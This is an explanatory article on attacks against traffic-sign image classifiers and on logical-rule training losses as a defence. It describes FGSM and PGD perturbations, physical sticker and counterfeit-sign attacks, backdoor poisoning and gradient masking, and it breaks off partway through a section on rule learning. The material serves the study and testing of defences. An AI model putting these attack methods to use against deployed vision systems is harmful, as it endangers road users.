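# Logical rules as loss terms for robust image classifiers

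## Why traffic-sign classifiers are attacked and what rules might add

A traffic-sign classifier is a program that takes a small photograph of a road sign and returns its class: stop, yield, speed limit 50 and so on. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are vulnerable to a well-documented attack in which someone who knows the network can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and make the network return the wrong class. One proposed remedy adds logical rules to the training. The network learns to predict attributes of the sign, such as its shape and colour, as well as its class. A rule loss, which is a term added to the training loss, grows whenever these predictions together violate a rule such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Traffic signs suit this approach because their shapes and colours follow a fixed code.

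In an automated vehicle, a detector first finds the sign in the camera frame, and the classifier then names it. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give two reasons why researchers so often study attacks on this step. Only a camera can read a sign, so lidar and other sensors cannot correct a mistake. Signs are also flat and printable, so researchers can make an altered one and test it on a road.

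### From pixels to class probabilities

A classifier receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses a network typical of research on signs, which takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layers are convolutions. Each one slides a set of small filters, mostly 5 by 5, across the image and computes how well the patch at each position matches each filter. Training sets the filters' values. Pooling layers between the convolutions keep only the largest response in each 2 by 2 block, and later convolutions combine the responses of earlier ones, roughly edges into corners and corners into outlines. After seven convolutions, two fully connected layers of 1,024 units each combine the responses from the whole image, and a last layer produces 43 numbers,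 one per class.

These last numbers are the logits, z₁ to z₄₃. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training then needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy. If y is the correct class, the loss is

L = −log p_y

The cross-entropy loss is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every weight, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, repeating the process over many passes through the images. Eykholt and colleagues' network, trained on both German and American signs, correctly classified 97.51% of 12,630 German test photographs.

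### Adversarial examples

An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles exchanged: hold the weights fixed, take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels uphill. The result, if it works, is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the classifier errs while a person still sees the same object. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

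x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, θ is the weights, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value. A common choice for ε is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attack change each value by at most eight levels.

Such small changes suffice because they add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a single linear unit with n weights of average size m. If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation, since it reports more non-linearity along the FGSM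 direction than along random ones, but the attack works either way.

FGSM takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and after every step the projection Π clips the image back into the permitted range around the original. The attack usually starts from a random point in that range, and a careful tester repeats it from several. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that attacks that use only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

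Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning they assume access to the network's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, but may use those outputs to train a substitute network and attack that, since adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Researchers report clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and adversarial accuracy, measured under a particular attack and perturbation budget. Adversarial accuracy means little unless the attack and budget are stated.

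### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss on a given image, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the perturbed images. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with PGD and then trains the classifier on the altered images with their correct labels.

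Adversarial training works, within limits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network kept an accuracy of 46% against PGD, far higher than an undefended network's but far lower than its own accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training is also slow. On handwritten digits, Eykholt and colleagues measured 236 milliseconds per training step with PGD and 22 without. Adversarial training is an alternative to rule losses but is also usually combined with them, and the combination needs careful comparison with adversarial training alone. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

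### Stickers, shadows, counterfeit signs and poisoned data

FGSM and PGD assume that the attacker can edit the image between the camera and the classifier. Someone at the roadside can only change the sign, or what lies between the sign and the lens. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that such a change must usually be much larger than a digital edit, because it has to remain effective across distances, viewing angles and weather, and after capture by the camera. In the best-known example, from 2017, a method called robust physical perturbations computes where to place a few black and white stickers and how to pattern them so that they resemble graffiti and mislead the classifier under varied conditions. Later attacks in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues use shadows, imitation raindrops and a translucent patch on the camera lens.

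In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank round signs until a classifier took them for traffic signs. Their method averages the gradient over randomly tilted, brightened and resized copies of the image, so that the result does not depend on one exact view. They printed two samples of each kind as posters and drove past them at about 10 miles per hour with a camera behind the windscreen. In frames where the detector found a sign, the classifier returned the attacker's chosen class 95.74% of the time for altered traffic signs, 95.24% for the custom round signs and 56.60% for the logos. One of the round signs carried the words "Hello, World", and the classifier returned "stop" with a confidence of 1.0, which contradicts the rule that stop signs are octagonal.

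Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker adds altered examples to the training set. In a backdoor attack, each altered example carries a small mark and a wrong label, and the trained network errs whenever the mark appears. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and Agiollo, 2026) tests such attacks on DeepProbLog, a system that passes a network's outputs through a logic program, in eight backdoor settings and four reasoning tasks. DeepProbLog resisted better than plain networks on average, but the advantage depended heavily on how strictly it enforced the reasoning and on whether the attacker's target was compatible with that reasoning, because logic offers no protection against a wrong answer that is consistent with it.

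### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A network can look robust only because its gradients are useless to gradient-based attacks, while adversarial examples lie as close to the image as ever. This is called gradient masking, and it can arise unintentionally. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on voting papers. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the softmax output to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which here is exactly zero. Every earlier layer then receives a zero gradient too, and PGD has no direction in which to move. In one of their networks this happened at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tested. They fixed the attack by targeting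 the difference between the logits and leaving out the softmax.

A rule loss that reaches its minimum only at fully confident outputs could in principle push a network into the same state, so the possibility bears directly on the studies of rules. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single year of a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They also listed symptoms that a reader can look for in a table of results:

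- FGSM does more damage than PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- A larger budget does not bring more successful attacks.

Attacks remain a problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence based on image compression that withstood attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks.

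Defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, treats the attacker's knowledge of the defence as part of any serious threat model. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack from their own inventors. They advise that whenever a defence changes the training loss, the tester should also reconsider the loss that the attack maximises. One of the thirteen defences trained the network to place each image close to a fixed target point for its class. An attack that aimed at those points directly, instead of using the usual cross-entropy loss, brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 0.5%. By the same reasoning, a fair test of a rule-trained classifier that also checks its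 answers against the rules would include an attacker who looks for wrong answers that obey them.

### The German benchmark

Most of this research uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), published in 2011. It contains more than 50,000 photographs of single signs in 43 classes, with 12,630 photographs reserved for testing. The images range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. Many are dark, and some classes have far more images than others.

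What matters for rules is how few shapes and colours the 43 classes share. Sorting them by appearance gives the following groups:

| Appearance | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, point up, red border | 15 | roadworks, slippery road, wild animals |
| White circle, red border | 12 | eight speed limits, no overtaking |
| Blue circle | 8 | keep right, ahead only, roundabout |
| White circle, dark diagonal stripe | 4 | end of a speed limit |
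| Unique in shape or colour | 4 | stop, yield, no entry, priority road |

Shape and colour together thus identify four classes, but only narrow the choice for the other 39. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 are both white circles with a red border, so an attacker who makes the network mistake one for the other breaks no rule about shape or colour. To cover that case, the network must also predict the icon or the number, and predicting "80" correctly is hardly easier than predicting the class.

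### The case for rules

Where signs differ in shape and colour, there is a good argument for using these attributes, because they are redundant evidence about the class. To turn a stop sign into a "keep right" sign without making the predictions contradict each other, an attacker must change the class from stop to keep right, the colour from red to blue and the shape from octagon to circle, all with one perturbation of limited size. The perturbations that change all three predictions are a subset of those that change the class, and the subset should be small if the predictions depend on different features of the image. An adversarial example also, by definition, still looks like a stop sign to a person, so a classifier can still use its red colour and eight corners.

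Eykholt and colleagues formalized this argument. Suppose one function extracts the colour and another the shape, each result permits a certain set of classes, and the classifier returns only the classes in both sets. They proved that if each function's output stays the same within some distance of an image, the combined output stays the same within the smaller of the two distances. They then tested colour alone. They produced about 16,000 altered stop signs that their classifier mistook for a blue or yellow sign, using 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. A separate colour extractor still returned "red" for more than 93% of them.

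That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the attack did not target the colour extractor. When Eykholt and colleagues searched for changes within the same budget that would alter the extracted colour, it stayed the same for only about 75% of the stop signs. The extractor also shared no layers with the classifier, because it was a hand-designed procedure that assigned each pixel to the nearest of three hues and took a weighted vote. An attribute head, a small output branch that predicts one attribute, normally shares its convolutional layers with the class output, so a perturbation that disturbs those layers may well change the predicted class and attributes together.

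Redundancy inside neural networks has a poor record as a defence. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke gave every class a binary codeword and trained a separate network for each bit, so that an attacker would have to flip several bits at once. Its inventors had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable steps from the calculation, attacked the combined output directly, and reduced its accuracy to below 5%. The argument for using shape and colour is similar, with attributes in place of arbitrary bits. Attributes may work better because they correspond to large, visible features of the image, but that needs separate evidence.

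The colour extractor and the codewords were both in operation when the attacked image arrived, whereas a rule loss acts only during training. The trained network returns the class with the largest logit. Unless the designer adds a separate check, nothing compares that class with the predicted attributes, so an attacker can change the class to "keep right" while the colour head still predicts red. Training with the rule can therefore protect the classifier only through its weights, by making the class output depend more on shape and colour than it otherwise would. Experiments have to show whether this happens, and whether the cause is the rule itself or the extra attribute labels and adversarial training that often come with it.

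## How a logical rule becomes a loss

Backpropagation needs a loss that changes gradually with the network's outputs, and a logical rule has only two values, true and false. In logical notation, the rule "a stop sign is red and octagonal" is an implication:

stop → (red ∧ octagon)

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The part before the arrow is the premise and the part after it is the conclusion. The rule is false only for a stop sign that is not red or not octagonal, so it is true of everything that is not a stop sign. The network, however, returns probabilities. For one photograph, it might give 0.7 to stop, 0.8 to red and 0.9 to octagon. A differentiable logic translates formulas into differentiable functions of such numbers, so that training can use their gradients. Several such logics exist. They differ in how large a violation they compute from the same three outputs and,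 more importantly, in which outputs they cause training to change.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as the probability that a statement is true. Imagine drawing a yes or a no for every output with that probability, independently of the others. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the draw satisfies the formula. For a formula α and output probabilities p₁ to pₙ, up to a constant factor, it is

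L(α, p) = −log Σ₍ₓ ⊨ α₎ [ Π₍ₓᵢ ₌ ₁₎ pᵢ · Π₍ₓᵢ ₌ ₀₎ (1 − pᵢ) ]

Here x is an assignment, a list with a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no) for every statement, and x ⊨ α means that x satisfies α. Each satisfying assignment enters the sum with its probability as its weight. The stop-sign rule has eight assignments, and five of them satisfy it:

| Stop | Red | Octagon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.504 |
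| no | yes | yes | 0.216 |
| no | no | yes | 0.054 |
| no | yes | no | 0.024 |
| no | no | no | 0.006 |

The probabilities add up to 0.804, so the loss is −log 0.804, or about 0.22.

The same definition covers the rule that exactly one class is correct. For three classes with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the assignments that satisfy the rule have probabilities 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024. Their sum is 0.582, and the loss is about 0.54. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.04. Minimising the loss makes the network more confident in some class, whether or not that class is correct. This requires no labels, so Xu and colleagues could also apply the loss to unlabelled images. The loss reaches zero only when the outputs are fully confident, so it also risks gradient masking.

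Because the semantic loss assumes that outputs are independent, it can penalise uncertainty that the image justifies. Suppose that a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a stop sign or a blue "keep right" sign. The outputs for stop, red and octagon should then all be 0.5. Both signs satisfy the rule, but the semantic loss is 0.47, because independent draws often combine "stop" with "not red".

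Xu and colleagues derived their definition from a list of requirements and proved that only this function meets them all, up to a constant factor. One requirement implies that logically equivalent formulas have the same loss. Another requires the loss for a single statement to match the cross-entropy for the corresponding label.

This link with cross-entropy shows that a rule can be equivalent to extra labels. Suppose the training program takes the premise from the correct label instead of the network's output. For every image labelled "stop", the rule then reduces to "red and octagon". Only one assignment satisfies that, so the loss is −log(red) − log(octagon), the same loss as training on the attribute labels "red" and "octagon". For rules of this kind, the rule loss differs from extra labels only when the network predicts the premise.

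### The cost of exact semantic loss

Listing assignments is easy for three statements, but each further statement doubles the number of assignments. The 43 class outputs for the German benchmark alone have 2⁴³ assignments, almost nine trillion. Computing the weighted sum is a standard problem called weighted model counting, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula.

Xu and colleagues avoid the list by compiling the formula once, before training, into a circuit in which every "and" gate multiplies its inputs and every "or" gate adds them. This gives the right probability only if the inputs of each "and" gate share no statements and the inputs of each "or" gate can never be true together, so the compiler has to rewrite the formula until both conditions hold. One pass up the circuit then computes the probability and one pass down computes the gradients, each in time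 proportional to the size of the circuit.

For the exactly-one rule, the work needed to compute the direct formula grows with the square of the number of classes, while the work for the compiled circuit grows only in proportion to the number of classes. The circuit needs less work because it reuses intermediate results. One can go through the classes in order and keep two running values: the probability of no yes so far and the probability of exactly one. For outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of exactly one is 0.7 after the first class, 0.62 after the second and 0.582 after the third, the same result as before.

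Some formulas have no small circuit, but traffic-sign rules have one. If every class has one colour and one shape, and the network predicts one class, one colour and one shape, the probability that the three predictions agree is a sum of only 43 products, one per class.

Xu and colleagues also tried a much harder formula, in which a network's outputs had to form a valid path across a 4-by-4 grid. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share of entirely correct ones from 6% to 29%. The share of correct individual outputs fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. A network can therefore learn to obey a rule much more often without getting more of its individual outputs right.

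### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics, which logicians developed for vague notions such as "tall", give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They compute the degree of a compound formula from the degrees of its parts, so the amount of computation grows only with the length of the formula. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies how a large collection of these logics behave as training losses.

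The function for "and" is a t-norm, written T(a, b). It must not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, must never fall when an input rises, and must return a when b is 1. Each t-norm has a matching function for "or", called a t-conorm:

S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b)

"Not a" is 1 − a. The last column below gives the degree of truth of "red and octagon" for outputs of 0.8 and 0.9.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | Red and octagon |
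|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.72 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.80 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.70 |
| Yager, exponent 2 | max(1 − √((1−a)² + (1−b)²), 0) | min(√(a² + b²), 1) | 0.78 |

The Yager logic is a family of logics that differ in one exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the Łukasiewicz logic, and as the exponent grows, the logic approaches the Gödel logic.

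There are two ways to construct an implication. An S-implication rewrites "a implies c" as "not a, or c" and applies the t-conorm to 1 − a and c. An R-implication is the largest degree b for which "a and b" is no truer than c, so it equals 1 whenever c is at least as true as a. The training program then minimises either one minus the rule's degree of truth or the negative logarithm of that degree.

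With the product logic and its S-implication, the stop-sign rule has a degree of truth of 1 − 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.804, which equals its probability under semantic loss. The values agree because the product is also the probability that independent events happen together, and because no statement occurs twice in the formula. If a designer splits the rule into the equivalent pair "stop implies red" and "stop implies octagon", "stop" occurs twice. The product logic then gives 0.86 × 0.93 = 0.7998, while the probability under semantic loss stays at 0.804.

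That difference is negligible, but others are not. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the exactly-one rule for comparison with their own loss. One equalled 1 for every output and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could not learn the rule from either.

### DL2

DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, starts from comparisons between numbers rather than from degrees of truth. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) sets out its translation. The comparison "x is at most y" becomes max(x − y, 0), which is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. "Not" has no translation of its own, so DL2 reverses the comparison.

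The loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. A sum is zero only if all its terms are, because none of them can be negative, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is.

To use DL2, the designer must choose thresholds. One version of the stop-sign rule is "if stop exceeds 0.5, red and octagon must each be at least 0.9", with the loss

max(stop − 0.5, 0) × [ max(0.9 − red, 0) + max(0.9 − octagon, 0) ]

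For outputs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.02. Unlike semantic loss, it does not train the network to be more confident once the outputs pass the thresholds.

DL2 can enforce a rule on inputs near each training image as well as on the image itself. It does this with a variant of adversarial training in which PGD searches for a nearby input that breaks the rule, rather than one that the network misclassifies.

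### Which outputs receive a signal

The gradient of a loss matters more than its value because the gradient determines what the network learns. Suppose the rule contains the conjunction "stop and red and octagon", and the network's outputs for the three are a = 0.7, b = 0.8 and c = 0.9. Under the product logic, the conjunction's degree of truth is abc. Its derivative is bc = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with respect to the stop output, ac = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for red and ab = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for octagon. Training therefore raises all three outputs, and the lowest rises fastest. The Gödel logic takes the minimum, 0.7, which depends only on the stop output, so the derivatives for red and octagon are zero.

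| Translation of "and" | Signals at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | Signals at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.72, 0.63, 0.56 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Logarithm of the product | 1.43, 1.25, 1.11 | 10, 5, 3.3 |
| Minimum (Gödel) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The right-hand column shows a weakness of the product. At outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the conjunction is almost certainly false, so the network needs a strong correction, but the signals are less than a tenth of their former size. Each signal is the product of the other outputs, so small outputs give even smaller signals. With n outputs all equal to v, each signal is vⁿ⁻¹. Taking the logarithm of the product solves this problem, because the derivative of log(abc) with respect to a is 1/a, whatever b and c are. Cross-entropy and semantic loss both contain this logarithm.

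The Łukasiewicz gradient is zero unless the outputs are high on average. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that only one in n! of all possible combinations of n inputs gives a nonzero gradient, which is one in six for three inputs and fewer than one in three million for ten.

The minimum always passes a signal to some output, but small changes can reverse the signal's direction. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example "(a or b) and (not a or c)", starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Training raises a until it passes 0.5, then lowers it again because "not a" has become the weaker part. As a result, a stays near 0.5, even though values such as a = 0 and b = 1 would fully satisfy the formula. From random starting values, gradient descent solved the formula 88.8% of the time.

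The choice also matters across images, because a rule that must hold for every image in a batch is a long conjunction. With the minimum, only the image that violates the rule most contributes to the gradient, and that image may be a genuine exception or mislabeled. The logarithm of the product gives a sum with one term per image, as in cross-entropy.

Van Krieken and colleagues got the best learning results by mixing functions from different logics, although these mixtures no longer obey the usual logical laws. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues likewise concluded that strong derivatives matter more than a logic's other theoretical properties, although the five logics they compared on German traffic signs gave similar results.

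### Satisfying a rule through a weak premise

An implication is true whenever its premise is false. A network can therefore reduce the loss for the stop-sign rule by predicting red and octagon more confidently, or by predicting stop less confidently. Consider the simpler rule "stop implies octagon", and suppose the premise a (stop) is 0.7 and an attack has reduced the conclusion c (octagon) to 0.1. The main fuzzy implications give very different training signals for these values. A negative signal below means training lowers the output.

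| Implication | Formula | Truth | Signal to stop | Signal to octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0.30 | −1 | 0 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.37 | −0.90 | +0.70 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 0.40 | −1 | +1 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.14 | −0.20 | +1.43 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.10 | 0 | +1 |

Semantic loss behaves much like the Reichenbach implication. On the full rule, with red still at 0.8, it lowers confidence in stop with a signal of 2.58 and raises confidence in octagon with a signal of 1.57. With the thresholds above, DL2's signals are 0.9 for lowering stop and 0.2 for raising octagon. Flinkow and colleagues write that DL2 cannot lower confidence in a premise, but the sign of the derivative in their table means that minimising the loss does lower it.

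Lowering the network's output for the premise is often correct. Van Krieken and colleagues discuss the rule that all ravens are black. When a network classifies something as a raven but not black, "raven" is more likely to be the mistake, because most non-black things are not ravens. Similarly, most signs without eight corners are not stop signs. But when a real stop sign is under attack, lowering the stop output helps the attacker.

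In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten rules about similar classes, such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, dog must be at least as probable as frog". They introduced the rules after ten passes of ordinary training, when the networks could already classify images. An otherwise identical network without the rules reached an accuracy of 62.8%. With the Reichenbach implication, accuracy fell to 13.1%, barely above the 10% expected by chance, while 99.9% of randomly perturbed images satisfied the rules. The network had learned to give "cat" a low probability even for images of cats.

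The results are mostly consistent with the table. Accuracy also collapsed with Kleene-Dienes (13.9%) and Łukasiewicz (18.7%), which send a strong signal to the premise. It fell much less with Goguen (52.5%) and Gödel (58.9%), which send it little or nothing. With DL2 it rose slightly, to 65.5%, possibly because its signal to the premise is proportional to how much the conclusion is violated, and that violation is small when two probabilities are close. Van Krieken and colleagues had proposed passing the Reichenbach value through an S-shaped curve as a remedy, but accuracy with that version was still only 16.1%.

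The problem can also occur without lowering accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with two rules, one with a premise about the total probability of the even digits and the other with a premise about the odd digits. With the Reichenbach implication, 99.94% of images satisfied both rules even under an attack designed to break them, compared with 25.18% without the rules. But one of the two rules held on every image only because its premise was false. Accuracy remained at 91% because the total for five digits can be low without changing which digit has the highest probability. A high rate of satisfied rules therefore means little unless researchers also report how often the premise was true.

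*Semantic Objective Functions* (Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle, 2024) traces a related weakness to the shape of the loss. Semantic loss is zero for any outputs that always satisfy the formula, so training can stop at whichever solution is nearest. In the paper's test, the formula was "exactly one of two statements is true". A model that started with nearly all its probability on one of the two solutions stayed there under semantic loss. With the paper's own loss, which measures the distance to an even spread over all solutions, the model learned both.

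Spreading probability evenly over a rule's solutions suits a program that should generate every valid combination, but it works poorly for a classifier. The stop-sign rule has five solutions and only one includes a stop sign, so an even spread would give "stop" a probability of 0.2 on every image.

### The weight λ

The training program minimises

cross-entropy + λ × rule loss

where the weight λ determines how much the rule counts. At λ = 0 the rule has no effect. What happens at higher values can be worked out for a stop sign with the correct label and outputs of 0.7 for stop, 0.8 for red and 0.1 for octagon. Cross-entropy raises the stop output with a signal of 1/0.7 = 1.43. Semantic loss lowers it with a signal of 2.58λ. The two balance at a λ of about 0.55, and above that value training reduces the probability of the correct class.

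If the red and octagon outputs stayed fixed, the stop output would settle at 1/(0.92 × (1 + λ)), which is 0.72 for λ = 0.5, 0.54 for λ = 1 and 0.18 for λ = 5. In practice, the rule also raises the octagon output, as do any attribute labels. Once the octagon output is high enough, the conflict disappears. The conflict persists on images where the network cannot learn the attribute, which probably include strongly perturbed ones.

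No value of λ suits all logics, because their losses have different scales. A fuzzy loss of one minus the degree of truth never exceeds 1, while DL2 and semantic loss have no upper limit. A comparison of logics at the same λ is therefore partly a comparison of scales. Flinkow and colleagues found that this had made an earlier comparison of theirs unfair. In 2024 they used GradNorm, a method that adjusts the weights during training so that both losses make progress at similar rates. Their later work on quantitative linear logic uses a simpler formula:

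λ = 0.5 × (size of the cross-entropy gradient) / (size of the rule gradient)

### Quantitative linear logic

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new logic to fix the vanishing gradients of earlier ones. When a logic uses the minimum for conjunction, only the weakest output receives a gradient. Under DL2 and the fuzzy R-implications, all gradients become zero as soon as the formula holds. Although a satisfied rule needs no correction, PGD then has no gradient to follow towards a violation around a training image that obeys the rule, so the logic itself causes gradient masking.

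Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no function on the real numbers has all three properties of an ideal "and", so any repair must give up at least one. An ideal "and" would be idempotent ("a and a" has the same value as a), associative (grouping does not matter) and shadow-lifting (raising either input always raises the result). The minimum, for example, is not shadow-lifting, and the product is not idempotent.

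Quantitative linear logic also gives up idempotence, but keeps the error to a fixed amount, (log 2)/p, where p is a parameter that the designer chooses. Values range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and lower means truer:

not a = −a

a and b = (1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

a or b = −(1/p) log(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ)

a implies b = b − a

As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values (the less true one), and "or" approaches the smaller. In that limit, a formula holds exactly when its value is zero or less. Satisfied formulas can therefore take a range of values instead of a single one, and the gradient continues through that range.

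The signals for "and" are positive and always add up to 1. To compare them with the earlier table, we can convert each output probability q to its negative log-odds, −log(q/(1 − q)). At p = 1, outputs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 then receive signals of 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, and outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 receive 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The weakest output receives the largest signal, no output receives zero, and the signals do not fade when all outputs are low.

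The experiments show that the old gradients can badly mislead a tester. One rule, for small pictures of clothes, required every garment logit to exceed every footwear logit when the picture showed a garment, and the reverse when it showed footwear. Flinkow and colleagues attacked networks trained with DL2. An attack that used DL2's own loss failed to break the rule on 99.8% of test images, while one that used the new logic's loss failed on 61.8%. A formal verifier, which tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget breaks the rule, confirmed it for only 31.0% of the images it checked. For networks trained with the new logic at p = 1, the verifier confirmed the rule for 97.4%, but clean accuracy fell by three percentage points.

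The Gödel logic did worse on handwritten digits, where the rule was that the correct class must keep the largest logit. The attack using Gödel logic failed to break this rule on 94.7% of images, compared with 0.3% for the attack using the new loss.

On that digit rule, the verifier confirmed 46.0% of images after training with the new logic at p = 5, compared with 10.4% for DL2 and none for the fuzzy logics. But this result owes little to logic. The rule is a conjunction of the comparisons zᵢ − z_y ≤ 0 over all classes i, where z_y is the logit of the correct class y. At p = 1 the new logic translates it into

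log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ − z_y) = −log p_y

which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With PGD supplying the altered images, the whole procedure is adversarial training, and p = 5 only concentrates the loss more on the strongest wrong class. The comparison has no separate baseline with adversarial training, and the networks are tiny, with convolutional layers of four and eight channels. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative and admit that they cannot fully explain why the new logic works better.

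The new logic does not solve the problem of the weak premise either. It defines "a implies b" as b − a, so training lowers the premise's truth value as strongly as it raises the conclusion's, and the premise's value can fall without limit. Whenever a rule in the experiments depended on the class of the image, its premise was the correct label, which training cannot change. The experiments therefore do not test a rule such as "stop implies red and octagon" with a predicted stop sign as its premise.

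## Where the rules come from

There are three common ways to obtain a rule for a rule loss. A program can learn it from example signs, a person can write it down, or a program can extract it from a network that already classifies the images. Papers of all three kinds may describe their rules as derived from image features, but the phrase has a different meaning in each:

| Source of the rule | Where the facts about an image come from | What determines the rule |
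|---|---|---|
| Inductive logic programming | Image-processing software or human labels | A search for a rule that fits the examples |
| Hand-written table | The class label, looked up in the table | A person's knowledge, such as the traffic code |
| Extraction from a network | The responses of learned filters | A search for a rule that can replace the network's last layers |

### Inductive logic programming

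Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from positive and negative examples and stated background facts. The background facts and the learned rule together should imply as many of the positive examples as possible and as few of the negative ones. Aleph, an older ILP system, can show how this works on six signs:

| Sign | Colours | Shape | Stop sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red, white | octagon | yes |
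| B | red, white | octagon | yes |
| C, speed limit | red, white | circle | no |
| D, yield | red, white | triangle | no |
| E, keep right | blue, white | circle | no |
| F, counterfeit | blue, white | octagon | no |

The user also writes mode declarations, which list what a rule may contain. Here the conclusion must be "X is a stop sign", and the conditions may mention colours and shapes. Aleph then repeats four steps:

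1. It chooses a positive example, say sign A.
2. It builds the most specific clause for that example, which contains every permitted fact about it: "X is a stop sign if X has red, X has white and X is an octagon."
3. It generalises by trying clauses with fewer of these conditions, shortest first. In the simplest scoring, each clause earns one point for every stop sign it matches and loses one for every other sign.
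4. It keeps the best clause, removes the positive examples that the clause covers, and starts again with any that remain.

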